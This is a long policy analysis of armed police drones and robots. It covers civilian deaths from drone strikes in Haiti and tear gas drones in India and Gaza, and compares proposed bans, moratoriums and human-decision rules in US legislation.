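Canada-Haiti's *Most Victims of Haiti’s Drone Strikes are Innocent Civilians*, an article on an advocacy site, puts the UN's total for drone deaths in 2025 at only about 400, almost 800 below the Human Rights Watch figure. Most of that gap disappears on a closer look. UN reporting attributed 547 deaths to drones by September 20, 2025. For the last three months of the year, BINUH gives 917 deaths in all operations against gangs and 498 in ground operations, which leaves those from the air:

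- 917 − 498 = 419 deaths from drones and helicopters
- 547 + 419 = 966 deaths

Human Rights Watch also covered the first three weeks of January, when strikes were frequent, so a total of around 1,200 is plausible.

BINUH's later figures come from BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a press release on the second quarter of 2026, and from Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which carries a UN summary of the third. Together with the earlier reports, they give these casualties among people with no gang links:

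| Period | Killed | Injured | Children killed or injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| October–December 2025 (includes helicopters) | 19 | 13 | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| April–June 2026 | 9 killed or injured | | 6 |
| July–September 2026 | at least 4 | 10 | at least 2 |

The sharp fall after March 2026 could mean that pilots became more careful, or simply that they flew fewer strikes.

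The figures for early 2026 also allow a comparison that favours the drones. Security forces killed 1,149 people in operations against gangs that quarter, 626 of them on the ground, so drones killed about 523. The shares of bystanders among the dead were:

- Drones: 41 ÷ 523 = about 8%
- Ground operations: 155 ÷ 626 = about 25%

By these figures, people outside the gangs made up a much smaller share of those killed by drone strikes than of those killed in police raids. People aimed the weapons in both cases, so human control as such can't explain the difference. The choice of targets may explain it, since drones often hit gang bases, while gunfire during raids spread through whole neighbourhoods.

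But the comparison is reliable only if the people labeled "gang members" really were gang members, which is hard to verify in areas that investigators can barely enter. RNDDH counted 11 people killed in a strike on downtown Port-au-Prince on September 6, 2025, with no information linking any of them to a gang, and 16 killed in another strike two weeks later. Those two strikes total 27 deaths, but BINUH recorded only 18 bystanders killed by drones in the whole quarter. The UN's bystander figures are best read as minimums. Canada-Haiti claims that most of the victims were innocent, but nobody has established that. Some of the gang members are children whom gangs forced to join, and BINUH says the law must treat them as victims.

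### The birthday party in Simon Pelé

The second of those September strikes is the best documented. On September 20, 2025, Steevenson Albert, who leads the gang in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, held a birthday party and invited local children to collect presents. RNDDH, which interviewed victims and relatives, reports that the children were waiting in a square called Nan Pak at about 7:25 p.m. when the first drone exploded there. A second drone then hit nearby, where a disc jockey had set up a sound system.

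RNDDH counted eight children and eight adults among the dead. They included a woman who ran a fried-food stall, a street vendor on his way home from work and a three-year-old sitting in front of her home with her mother. Human Rights Watch, however, found that ten people who weren't gang members had died, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026), while BINUH recorded four children killed and nine injured. Albert was still alive, and he collected the bodies and helped pay for funerals. Some parents accepted his help because they had no money and the state had offered nothing.

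RNDDH concludes that from late August the operators "appear to have begun targeting civilians". The two strikes could also have resulted from bad information, poor aim or indifference to who was nearby, so they don't prove that anyone meant to kill children.

### Bad aim and bad orders

Better control of the drone prevents a pilot from hitting the wrong place, but not from hitting the intended place when nobody should have attacked it.

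A few incidents look like failures of control. On March 11, 2026, a drone fell into the yard of a house in the Martissant neighbourhood and badly injured two girls aged seven and nine, one of whom lost a foot. BINUH doesn't explain why it fell, but the yard is unlikely to have been the target. The accident that killed the two SWAT officers was also a failure to control the weapon, but it happened on the ground, so a rule about who steers the drone would not have prevented it.

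The attack in Simon Pelé probably involved both kinds. If the operators were aiming at the gang's party and the first drone exploded over the children by mistake, they lost control of where it went. But even an accurate hit on the dance area would have struck a crowd that included neighbours. Whoever approved the attack either didn't know that residents would be there or accepted that some would die. A camera on the drone might have shown the pilot a crowd, but that protects people only if the pilot must then call off the strike, and no public rule requires this.

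The planned killings violate human rights standards for policing, which allow officers to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A pilot who kills the intended target while that person threatens nobody violates these standards, even with perfect control of the drone. Human Rights Watch concluded that many of the attacks appear to be unlawful killings of this kind, WTOP reports. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called the lethal force unnecessary, disproportionate and probably illegal.

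The answer partly depends on which law applies. If the fighting in Haiti amounts to an armed conflict, the law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. RNDDH invokes that law when it demands that operators distinguish gang members from civilians. But the law also requires attackers to take precautions and forbids strikes likely to cause excessive civilian harm, so it wouldn't excuse attacking people at a party without trying to find out who they were.

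An investigation could establish what the pilot saw, who gave the order and what they knew. In its reports on late 2025 and early 2026, BINUH said it had received no information that the authorities had opened any inquiry into deaths and injuries from these operations. Without an inquiry, outsiders can't tell for most of the 141 operations whether the pilot aimed badly or the order was wrong, and the task force has little reason to correct either problem.

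### The case for the drones

Haiti's government argues that it faces gangs who massacre people and has few other means of stopping them. "Our government is doing what it can with everything it has," says a defender of the campaign in VOI's *UN Human Rights Chief Says Use Of Drones By Haiti May Break*. The scale of the violence makes this a serious argument. One night in January 2026, one gang shot 16 people dead in their beds in the hills above the capital.

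Even RNDDH accepts that police often can't reach gang strongholds, and that drones can be an effective tool "when used appropriately". The Global Initiative found that drones forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daytime attacks harder. BINUH reported in early 2026 that gangs had withdrawn from several neighbourhoods, and that a maternity ward, some schools and street markets had partly reopened. Ground operations also contributed to these changes.

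The gains also look fragile. By the autumn, gangs had regained a foothold in areas such as Bel Air. The Global Initiative reports that gang leaders have responded to the drones by digging shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians. This makes it more important for operators to be willing to abandon a strike, since attacking anyway would endanger those civilians, even if it showed leaders that the tactic doesn't protect them. But if operators always hold fire, leaders will learn that civilians are a reliable shield. Leaving the choice to each pilot doesn't remove this dilemma.

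### Tear gas over the farmers in Haryana

Police in India have used drones to drop tear gas, a much milder weapon. In February 2024, farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. Police in the neighbouring state of Haryana blocked the road at the Shambhu border crossing and dropped tear gas canisters on them from drones, which reportedly came from a company owned by the Haryana government. India's Border Security Force had developed a similar tear gas launcher for drones in 2022, but ordinary state police used the drones at Shambhu.

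Police said they were responding to protesters who threw stones and tried to break through the barricades. The farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' propellers. Both sides reported injuries, but there appears to be no public count of how many were caused by gas dropped from drones rather than by gas fired by hand or rubber pellets. A young farmer, Shubhkaran Singh, was fatally shot at another crossing that month, so his death is not evidence of harm from the drones. The regional high court ordered a judicial inquiry into his death.

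The main official complaint about the drones came from a district official in Punjab, who objected that Haryana's police were flying them across the state line. Haryana's home minister criticised the objection. Neither government seems to have disputed who controlled the release.

### Tear gas at the Gaza fence

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinians near the Gaza fence in March 2018, at the start of a long series of mass protests. The army was in charge of the area, and the Border Police, a paramilitary branch of the national police, flew at least some of the drones. The drones were small multirotors that released canisters over the crowd. The Border Police's commander defended them, saying they kept his personnel out of danger and reached places his personnel couldn't.

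Gas affected large numbers of people at the protests, but the injuries are again hard to attribute to drones because soldiers also fired gas from the ground. A UN commission of inquiry found that live ammunition caused nearly all of the deaths in 2018, and Israel rejected its report. In May 2018, Israel's High Court dismissed a challenge to the rules on opening fire, but the case concerned bullets, not gas from drones.

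There is no evidence from Haryana or Gaza that drone pilots protected bystanders, or that they injured more of them than officers with launchers would have. A pilot can choose where a canister lands, and so may avoid hitting someone on the head. But the wind then spreads the gas, and the pilot can't keep it away from a child, a medic or somebody trying to leave. A rule that protected these people would have to settle, before any gas is released, when police may gas a crowd at all and whether the people in it have a clear way out.

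## Proposed rules: a full ban or a human decision on force

In Haiti, people chose the targets, as far as anyone outside the task force can tell, and bystanders still died. Some campaigners conclude that police shouldn't have armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Others would allow some weapons if a person decides on each use of force. American legislators have received more proposals for bans than for human-decision rules. Two of the bills, in Massachusetts and New York State, are bans with a few exceptions, though they look like compromises.

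### EFF's case against remote control

EFF has argued since 2021 that police should not put weapons on any drone or ground robot. The ban would cover remotely controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, and tear gas as well as bullets. EFF would make no exception even for a case like Dallas in 2016.

Part of the argument is that face recognition, gunshot detectors and plate readers already raise false alarms that send armed officers after innocent people. If an armed drone acted on such an alarm by itself, no officer would be there to notice the mistake. After a wrongful killing, the police and the manufacturer could blame each other, and the manufacturer could refuse to explain its program by calling it a trade secret.

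A human pilot would address much of that, but EFF has separate objections to remote control. It shares the usual worries about a distant officer's judgement, and it expects police to use armed robots most in Black, Latino and immigrant communities that they already over-police. Hackers have taken control of police surveillance cameras before, and EFF expects them to try the same with the weapons.

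Requiring a human decision can increase the risk of hacking, an objection that deserves more attention than it usually gets. A drone that fires only on a distant pilot's command needs a data link, and anyone who takes over the link can fire the weapon. Jamming the link is less dangerous, since the drone then can't fire. Good encryption would help, but it wouldn't prevent a careless mistake like San Francisco's unprotected link, which would have been far more serious if it had exposed a weapon's controls.

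EFF's example of equipment spreading beyond its original purpose is the cell-site simulator, which locates phones by imitating a phone mast. It was developed for foreign battlefields, and American police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. The studies of ordinary Tasers in Chicago and Britain are better evidence that a weapon can lead police to use more force, because tracking a phone is easier to do casually than spraying or shooting someone.

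In June, Guariglia (2026) made the position more specific in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*. Guariglia argues that San Francisco's 2022 reversal on deadly force by robot was not enough, because a good policy has to cover both drones and ground robots and rule out lesser injuries as well. EFF lists pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and "kinetic strikes", which would include ramming. Under this proposal, cities and states would not buy weaponised machines at all. Police could keep multi-purpose drones, but rules should stop them from using those drones to hurt anyone.

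In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) called for legislation again in November and wrote that many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is too sweeping, because section 363 restricts dangerous weapons on drones and some states have their own bans. The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* lists seven states that had barred police from using armed drones by 2017, and Florida followed later that year. But many states have no such law, and section 363 doesn't cover ground robots.

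Governments at a UN conference agreed on November 21, 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Those talks concern war, not policing.

### Fifteen lines for New York City

In early 2021, New York police took an unarmed, 70-pound Boston Dynamics robot dog to an incident in the Bronx, and videos of it caused an outcry. The following month, council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a bill that is the shortest of the proposed bans. According to Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, it was just fifteen lines long.

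The bill barred the police department from authorising anyone to use, try to use or threaten to use an armed robot, or to use any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury". In his announcement, Council Member Ben Kallos described the ban as covering both remote and autonomous robots, so the bill didn't need to define either.

Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* urged officials elsewhere to copy the bill. It argued mainly that a machine which selects and attacks people without meaningful human control "crosses a moral line". That argument supports banning autonomous weapons, but the bill would also have banned robots that an officer steers and fires by hand. Human Rights Watch's later count of the dead in Haiti helps to justify this wider ban, since it shows that armed drones can kill many people even when humans control them.

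The council apparently did not pass the bill, since Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced a very similar one on April 30, 2026. intro.nyc's *Prohibiting the police department from using a robot armed with a weapon* (2026) lists the new bill as being before the Committee on Public Safety.

The 2026 version drops the words "death or serious", so it would ban any use of a robot that is substantially likely to cause physical injury. The change matters most for unarmed robots. Under the 2021 wording, police could have bumped someone with a light drone if a bruise was the worst likely result. The 2026 wording would probably forbid that, and it would also forbid using a robot to pull a knife from someone's hand if the blade was likely to cut them.

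New York's police robots already aren't allowed to carry weapons, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, and Gutiérrez calls the bill "a proactive approach". A law would make the ban harder to reverse, because a department can rewrite its own manual without a vote, as New Orleans police did. Critics quoted in Fox 5 NY's *City Council bill would ban weaponized NYPD robot dogs* argue that police shouldn't lose access to effective technology as threats change.

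### Exceptions for bombs and walls

The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025) would go further than New York City in one respect, by applying to everyone. It would be a crime to make, sell, possess or operate a robotic device "equipped or mounted with a weapon", punishable by 18 months to five years in custody for a first offence. The bill covers people "whether or not acting under color of law", so it would apply to police.

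Under three exceptions, police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to conduct related testing and training. None of these exceptions permits force against a person, even if a human makes the decision.

The Dallas case shows how narrow the second exception is. Before officers thought of sending a bomb to Micah Johnson, they considered blowing a hole in a wall so that a sniper could see him. Under the Massachusetts bill, a robot could have placed the charge for the hole, but not the one that killed him. This distinction could be hard to apply in practice, because a charge that destroys a wall can also kill the man behind it. A court would presumably have to decide whether the officers meant to destroy the wall or kill the man.

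The ban isn't limited to police, so a company like Mithril couldn't keep drones with pepper gel in a Massachusetts school. But the bill, like California's, defines a weapon by what a device is designed to do, so it wouldn't cover a magnet and probably wouldn't cover a bare drone that rams somebody. A separate clause makes it a crime to use a robot to "physically restrain" a person, which might cover a drone that pins someone down but not one that hits them and flies off.

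The sponsors first filed the bill in 2023 with support from civil liberties groups and the robotics industry. In the ACLU of Massachusetts's announcement, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics argued that makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots threaten public trust in the technology. The company has a commercial reason to want this law, since a viral video of a robot that someone else fitted with a flamethrower could put off its customers. Its argument may still be right, and its commercial interest helps explain why the bill covers civilians.

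The bill's wording may still change. The Massachusetts Legislature replaced the House bill with a new draft in October 2025. In May 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee rewrote it again as *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) and recommended that it pass. Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026) reported that the House had scheduled a vote for May 20. The Senate's version was still in the Senate Ways and Means Committee on June 30, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

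New York State has a similar bill. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) includes the same words about acting "under color of law", so it would cover police. Government officials could use an armed robot or drone only to dispose of explosives, to train for that, or to destroy property during an imminent, deadly threat, so police could not use one to shoot or spray a suspect. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* was partly wrong to report that the ban would not apply to people who work in law enforcement.

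The misreading is understandable. When the sponsors introduced an earlier version in 2024, they promised in their announcement, New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics*, to allow "lifesaving uses by law enforcement", which sounds much broader than blowing up a door.

Violators would pay a civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000, and injured people could sue. The bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter. This requirement doesn't cover drones, because it applies only to a "robotic device", which the bill defines as a machine that moves on the ground. That may be a drafting mistake, since the weapon ban names both robotic devices and drones.

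Broad definitions create smaller problems too. In a comment on the bill, a competitor in combat robotics, a sport in which machines attack each other with blades and flamethrowers, asked for an exemption. Massachusetts would let the attorney general grant waivers for education and entertainment.

The New York bill went to the Senate's Consumer Protection Committee on January 7, 2026, according to BillTrack50. A rival bill reached committee the same day. It would bar police from using armed robots, unarmed robots that might injure someone, or robots for surveillance, according to the summary in LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). If "robot" includes drones, the rival bill would end most DFR flights. EFF's much narrower proposal would leave camera drones in service.

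### The Policing Project's moratorium

Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a template for regulators, covers both drones and ground robots. It proposes a moratorium on force instead of a permanent ban. While it lasted, police could not:

- equip a robot with a weapon for use against a person;
- use a robot, or anything attached to it, in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone;
- use a robot to physically threaten a person.

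The Policing Project argues that arming robots is too risky for now because police departments lack effective oversight and the law often shields officers from liability. It adds that researchers know too little about how such robots would affect people. A task force could study the products on the market, public opinion in the places where police would use armed robots most, and the safeguards the robots would need. It could also propose removing legal immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone.

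Unlike EFF's ban, the proposed moratorium allows for evidence to change the answer. But the proposal sets no date or test for ending it. The moratorium could last indefinitely if nobody sets up the task force, or end after one favourable report.

The project also argues that people who want armed robots could lose more without a temporary ban than with one. If a department tries an armed robot without any rules and badly hurts somebody, the public might turn against all police robots, including those that search for missing people.

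A separate rule covers contact that isn't meant as force. A police robot should not intentionally touch a person without consent, make an object touch them, or block their way. The rule has exceptions for protecting that person during a search and rescue, and for keeping people away from a hazard.

The rule doesn't mention masks or disarming, but it comes closer to addressing them than the weapon bans do. It would probably prohibit a drone from pulling off someone's mask to identify them, though the rescue exception might allow a drone to remove a mask from an unconscious person who couldn't breathe.

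The Sacramento knife case is harder to classify. The magnet touched the knife rather than the man, but it dragged the handle out of his fingers. If that counts as making an object touch him, the sheriff would need an exception. A knife is a hazard, but the exception's wording seems better suited to stopping people from walking into a chemical spill. A legislature that wanted to allow this kind of disarming should say so explicitly.

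The Policing Project proposes a human-decision rule for functions other than force. Human operators would decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people. If an algorithm recommends sending the robot somewhere, a person must be in the loop. Software may avoid obstacles by itself. Only a human may hold a two-way conversation through the robot, and must begin by giving their name and agency.

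So one set of rules can ban some uses of a drone and require a human to decide on others. The drone's pilot would have to decide whether to follow or talk to someone, and nobody would be allowed to use the drone to hurt them.

The project would also require the robot to log the operator's commands automatically. The logs would be useful under any rule that allows force, because they could show whether a pilot approved a target one second or one hour before the weapon fired, though not how well the pilot understood the scene. According to a footnote, courts have probably not yet defined how much control an operator needs, and they could look to research on how people work with robots.

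### Sinclair's tiers and who pays

Sinclair would allow far more, including deadly force by a pilot and less-lethal force by software, as long as the machine works with a human partner.

The partnership requirement comes from a wider rule against robots patrolling alone. Robots could work independently only on limited tasks, such as analysing a crime scene, with a person supervising on site. Sinclair would also ban all force from large, high-flying drones like the military Predator, even with a pilot, because police could otherwise keep one circling over a city ready to strike.

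To justify letting software use less-lethal force, Sinclair adapts principles that the scholar Alan Schuller proposed for weapons in war. One is that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to a computer. Sinclair reads this as allowing a computer to decide on milder force, as long as the machine behaves predictably. Designers could program it to use force only if every condition for force was met, and the officer beside it could interrupt.

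The first safeguard is good because a person under stress may well fire before checking everything, and software wouldn't. The software could still be wrong about whether a condition had been met. The officer's ability to interrupt is worth much less, because the officer can't stop pepper spray that has already left the nozzle.

Sorting weapons by their intended effect is also a problem, and Sinclair acknowledges that courts are reluctant to do it. A machine allowed to use only a Taser could still make a decision that kills someone, which Schuller's principle was meant to prevent.

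Sinclair proposes strict civil liability for deaths and serious injuries. The police agency would have to pay, though it could try to bring the manufacturer into the lawsuit. This would largely address EFF's worry about trade secrets, since a family wouldn't need to find out why the software failed. It wouldn't help someone who was wrongly sprayed by the software but recovered within the hour.

Sinclair also hopes the cost would discourage smaller departments from buying these machines. That might reduce the danger Axon's ethics board saw in selling to thousands of agencies of uneven quality. But the cost might barely affect a city with good insurance, so liability alone is a weak way to decide who gets the weapon.

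The proposals differ on four hypothetical actions. In each, an officer on foot could lawfully have used similar force, and a human partner is nearby.

| Proposal | Pilot uses pepper spray | Software uses pepper spray | Pilot rams a suspect | Pilot takes a knife with a magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | No | No | No | Yes, if nobody gets hurt |
| New York City bill, 2026 | No | No | No, if injury is substantially likely | Yes, unless injury is substantially likely |
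| Massachusetts bill, 2025 text | No | No | Not clearly banned | Probably yes |
| New York State bill | No | No | Not clearly banned | Probably yes |
| Policing Project | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Sinclair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

North Dakota's 2025 law allows pepper spray only if a person fires it, and Axon's ethics board drafted similar conditions for a Taser drone. None of the bills in the table has such a provision for pepper spray.

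### What police groups want

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the clearest official argument against a full ban when he vetoed AB 2681 in September 2024. The bill deliberately had no exception for police, according to POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Newsom wrote that officers sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force to armed, barricaded suspects, to drive them into the open or protect officers. According to the magazine, this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

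The argument is still reasonable. If police can't send gas in by robot, an officer may have to carry it in, and an officer who meets an armed man in a hallway may shoot him. But Newsom was describing robots, and his example doesn't show that police need the same power from the air.

Police organisations disagree about arming drones. The International Association of Chiefs of Police opposed any weapons on police drones when Enemark wrote in 2021, while the Fraternal Order of Police now wants the FAA to authorise some. Perhaps chiefs give more weight to public support because they are accountable for it, while the Fraternal Order, which represents officers, puts their safety first.

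Senator Jim Justice (2026) introduced a bill that would do roughly what the Fraternal Order asked. Under the De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act, the FAA would study police drones armed with non-lethal weapons such as Tasers. The drones would be for situations like an active shooter or a hostage-taking, and SWAT teams would get a streamlined approval process. Justice says drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force".

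That is an overstatement, because Tasers can kill and body armour stops them. The senator's summary of the bill includes no requirement that a person aim or fire the weapon, though the FAA could presumably impose one.

The National Police Association has endorsed the House version. The Droning Company's *The National Police Association Endorses De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act* (2026) wrongly claims that the 2018 aviation law generally stops police from using drones in federally regulated airspace. Section 363 of that law restricts only dangerous weapons, and police fly camera drones every day. The error implies that police need the bill to send drones to emergencies at all, when the bill would actually let those drones carry Tasers.

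### Manufacturers' promises

In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed several companies that restricted the use of their products as weapons. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale prohibited customers from using its robot to "harm or intimidate any person or animal", and Skydio had similar measures. Human Rights Watch considered such promises only a start, and Skydio's actions since then have shown why they are not enough.

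Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, now thinks it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses they think are bad. EFF concludes that Skydio won't restrict any of its customers, which goes further than Bry's remarks about the military. Even so, a police department that relied on Skydio's old promise would now have good reason to ask for a new one in writing.

DJI, which made the Sacramento drone, said in 2022 that it opposed attempts to attach weapons to its products, but soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from DJI drones anyway. A manufacturer can refuse to build a weapon mount or write aiming software, but it can do little to stop a customer from taping a weapon to a drone. A manufacturer's promise not to arm its drones is therefore more useful against a finished product, such as Axon's Taser drone, than against an armed drone that officers improvise during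 a standoff.

The Policing Project would strengthen these promises by requiring vendors to be able to disable a robot, or some of its features, if an agency broke the law or the terms of service. That could stop repeated misuse, but the company would be policing its own customer and might lose the next contract as a result. A remote off switch would also give hackers another way to break into the robot.

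### What each approach risks

A ban on weapons is easy to check because a gun or spray canister attached to a drone is visible. A rule that a person must decide when to fire is harder to check, since the drone looks the same if a program makes that decision. North Dakota tries to solve this by requiring weapons that "cannot be activated autonomously", but an inspector would have to examine the software to confirm that, and the next update could remove the restriction.

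A ban is much less simple once it also covers harm by unarmed drones. EFF, the New York City bill and the Policing Project all include such harm, with good reason, since a drone can injure someone without carrying a weapon. But whether ramming was "substantially likely" to injure a person depends on the drone's speed, the person's age and where the drone hit. A court would then have to weigh the details of the incident, much as it does under the Fourth Amendment.

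In most years, police would probably give up little under a full ban on lethal weapons. The Policing Project notes that American police had not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas. But the ban could matter a great deal if officers faced a gunman they couldn't reach in any other way, because one such person can kill many people.

A ban on less-lethal weapons would have a bigger downside, because police face barricaded suspects, Newsom's example, much more often. A legislature could reasonably avoid some of that downside by letting a person fire less-lethal weapons from a ground robot while keeping them off drones, although EFF would object that this makes armed robots seem normal. A slow ground robot can deliver tear gas inside a surrounded house, but police are unlikely to drive it into a march or send it to every 911 call. A drone is fast and cheap enough for both.

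The usual objection to any such permission is that it will grow, and there is some evidence for this. Axon's plans went from a police trial in a few cities to drones in school ceilings within weeks. Texas legislators turned a proposed near-total ban on deadly force by drone into a rule about autonomy before they passed it. But existing bans can weaken too. New Orleans had a flat ban when someone drafted an exception for the superintendent. In 2025, North Dakota instead tightened a law that had restricted only lethal weapons.

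The greater danger with a human-decision rule is that practice can change without any change to the text. Police might start by sending an armed drone only to gunmen, with a dedicated pilot a street away. Five years later they might send it to bar fights, with one pilot across town watching four drones, and a person would still press the button every time. Under a statutory ban, police would have to break the law or persuade legislators to change it in public before they could use an armed drone at a bar fight.

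Legislators could write some of those limits into the permission by listing the emergencies that qualify and requiring a dedicated pilot. They could also require police to publish each use, as Massachusetts proposes for all police robots, and make the permission expire after two or three years. Police would then have to remove the weapons unless legislators renewed the permission. Unlike a moratorium, such a trial would produce evidence about real incidents, but people could be injured during it.
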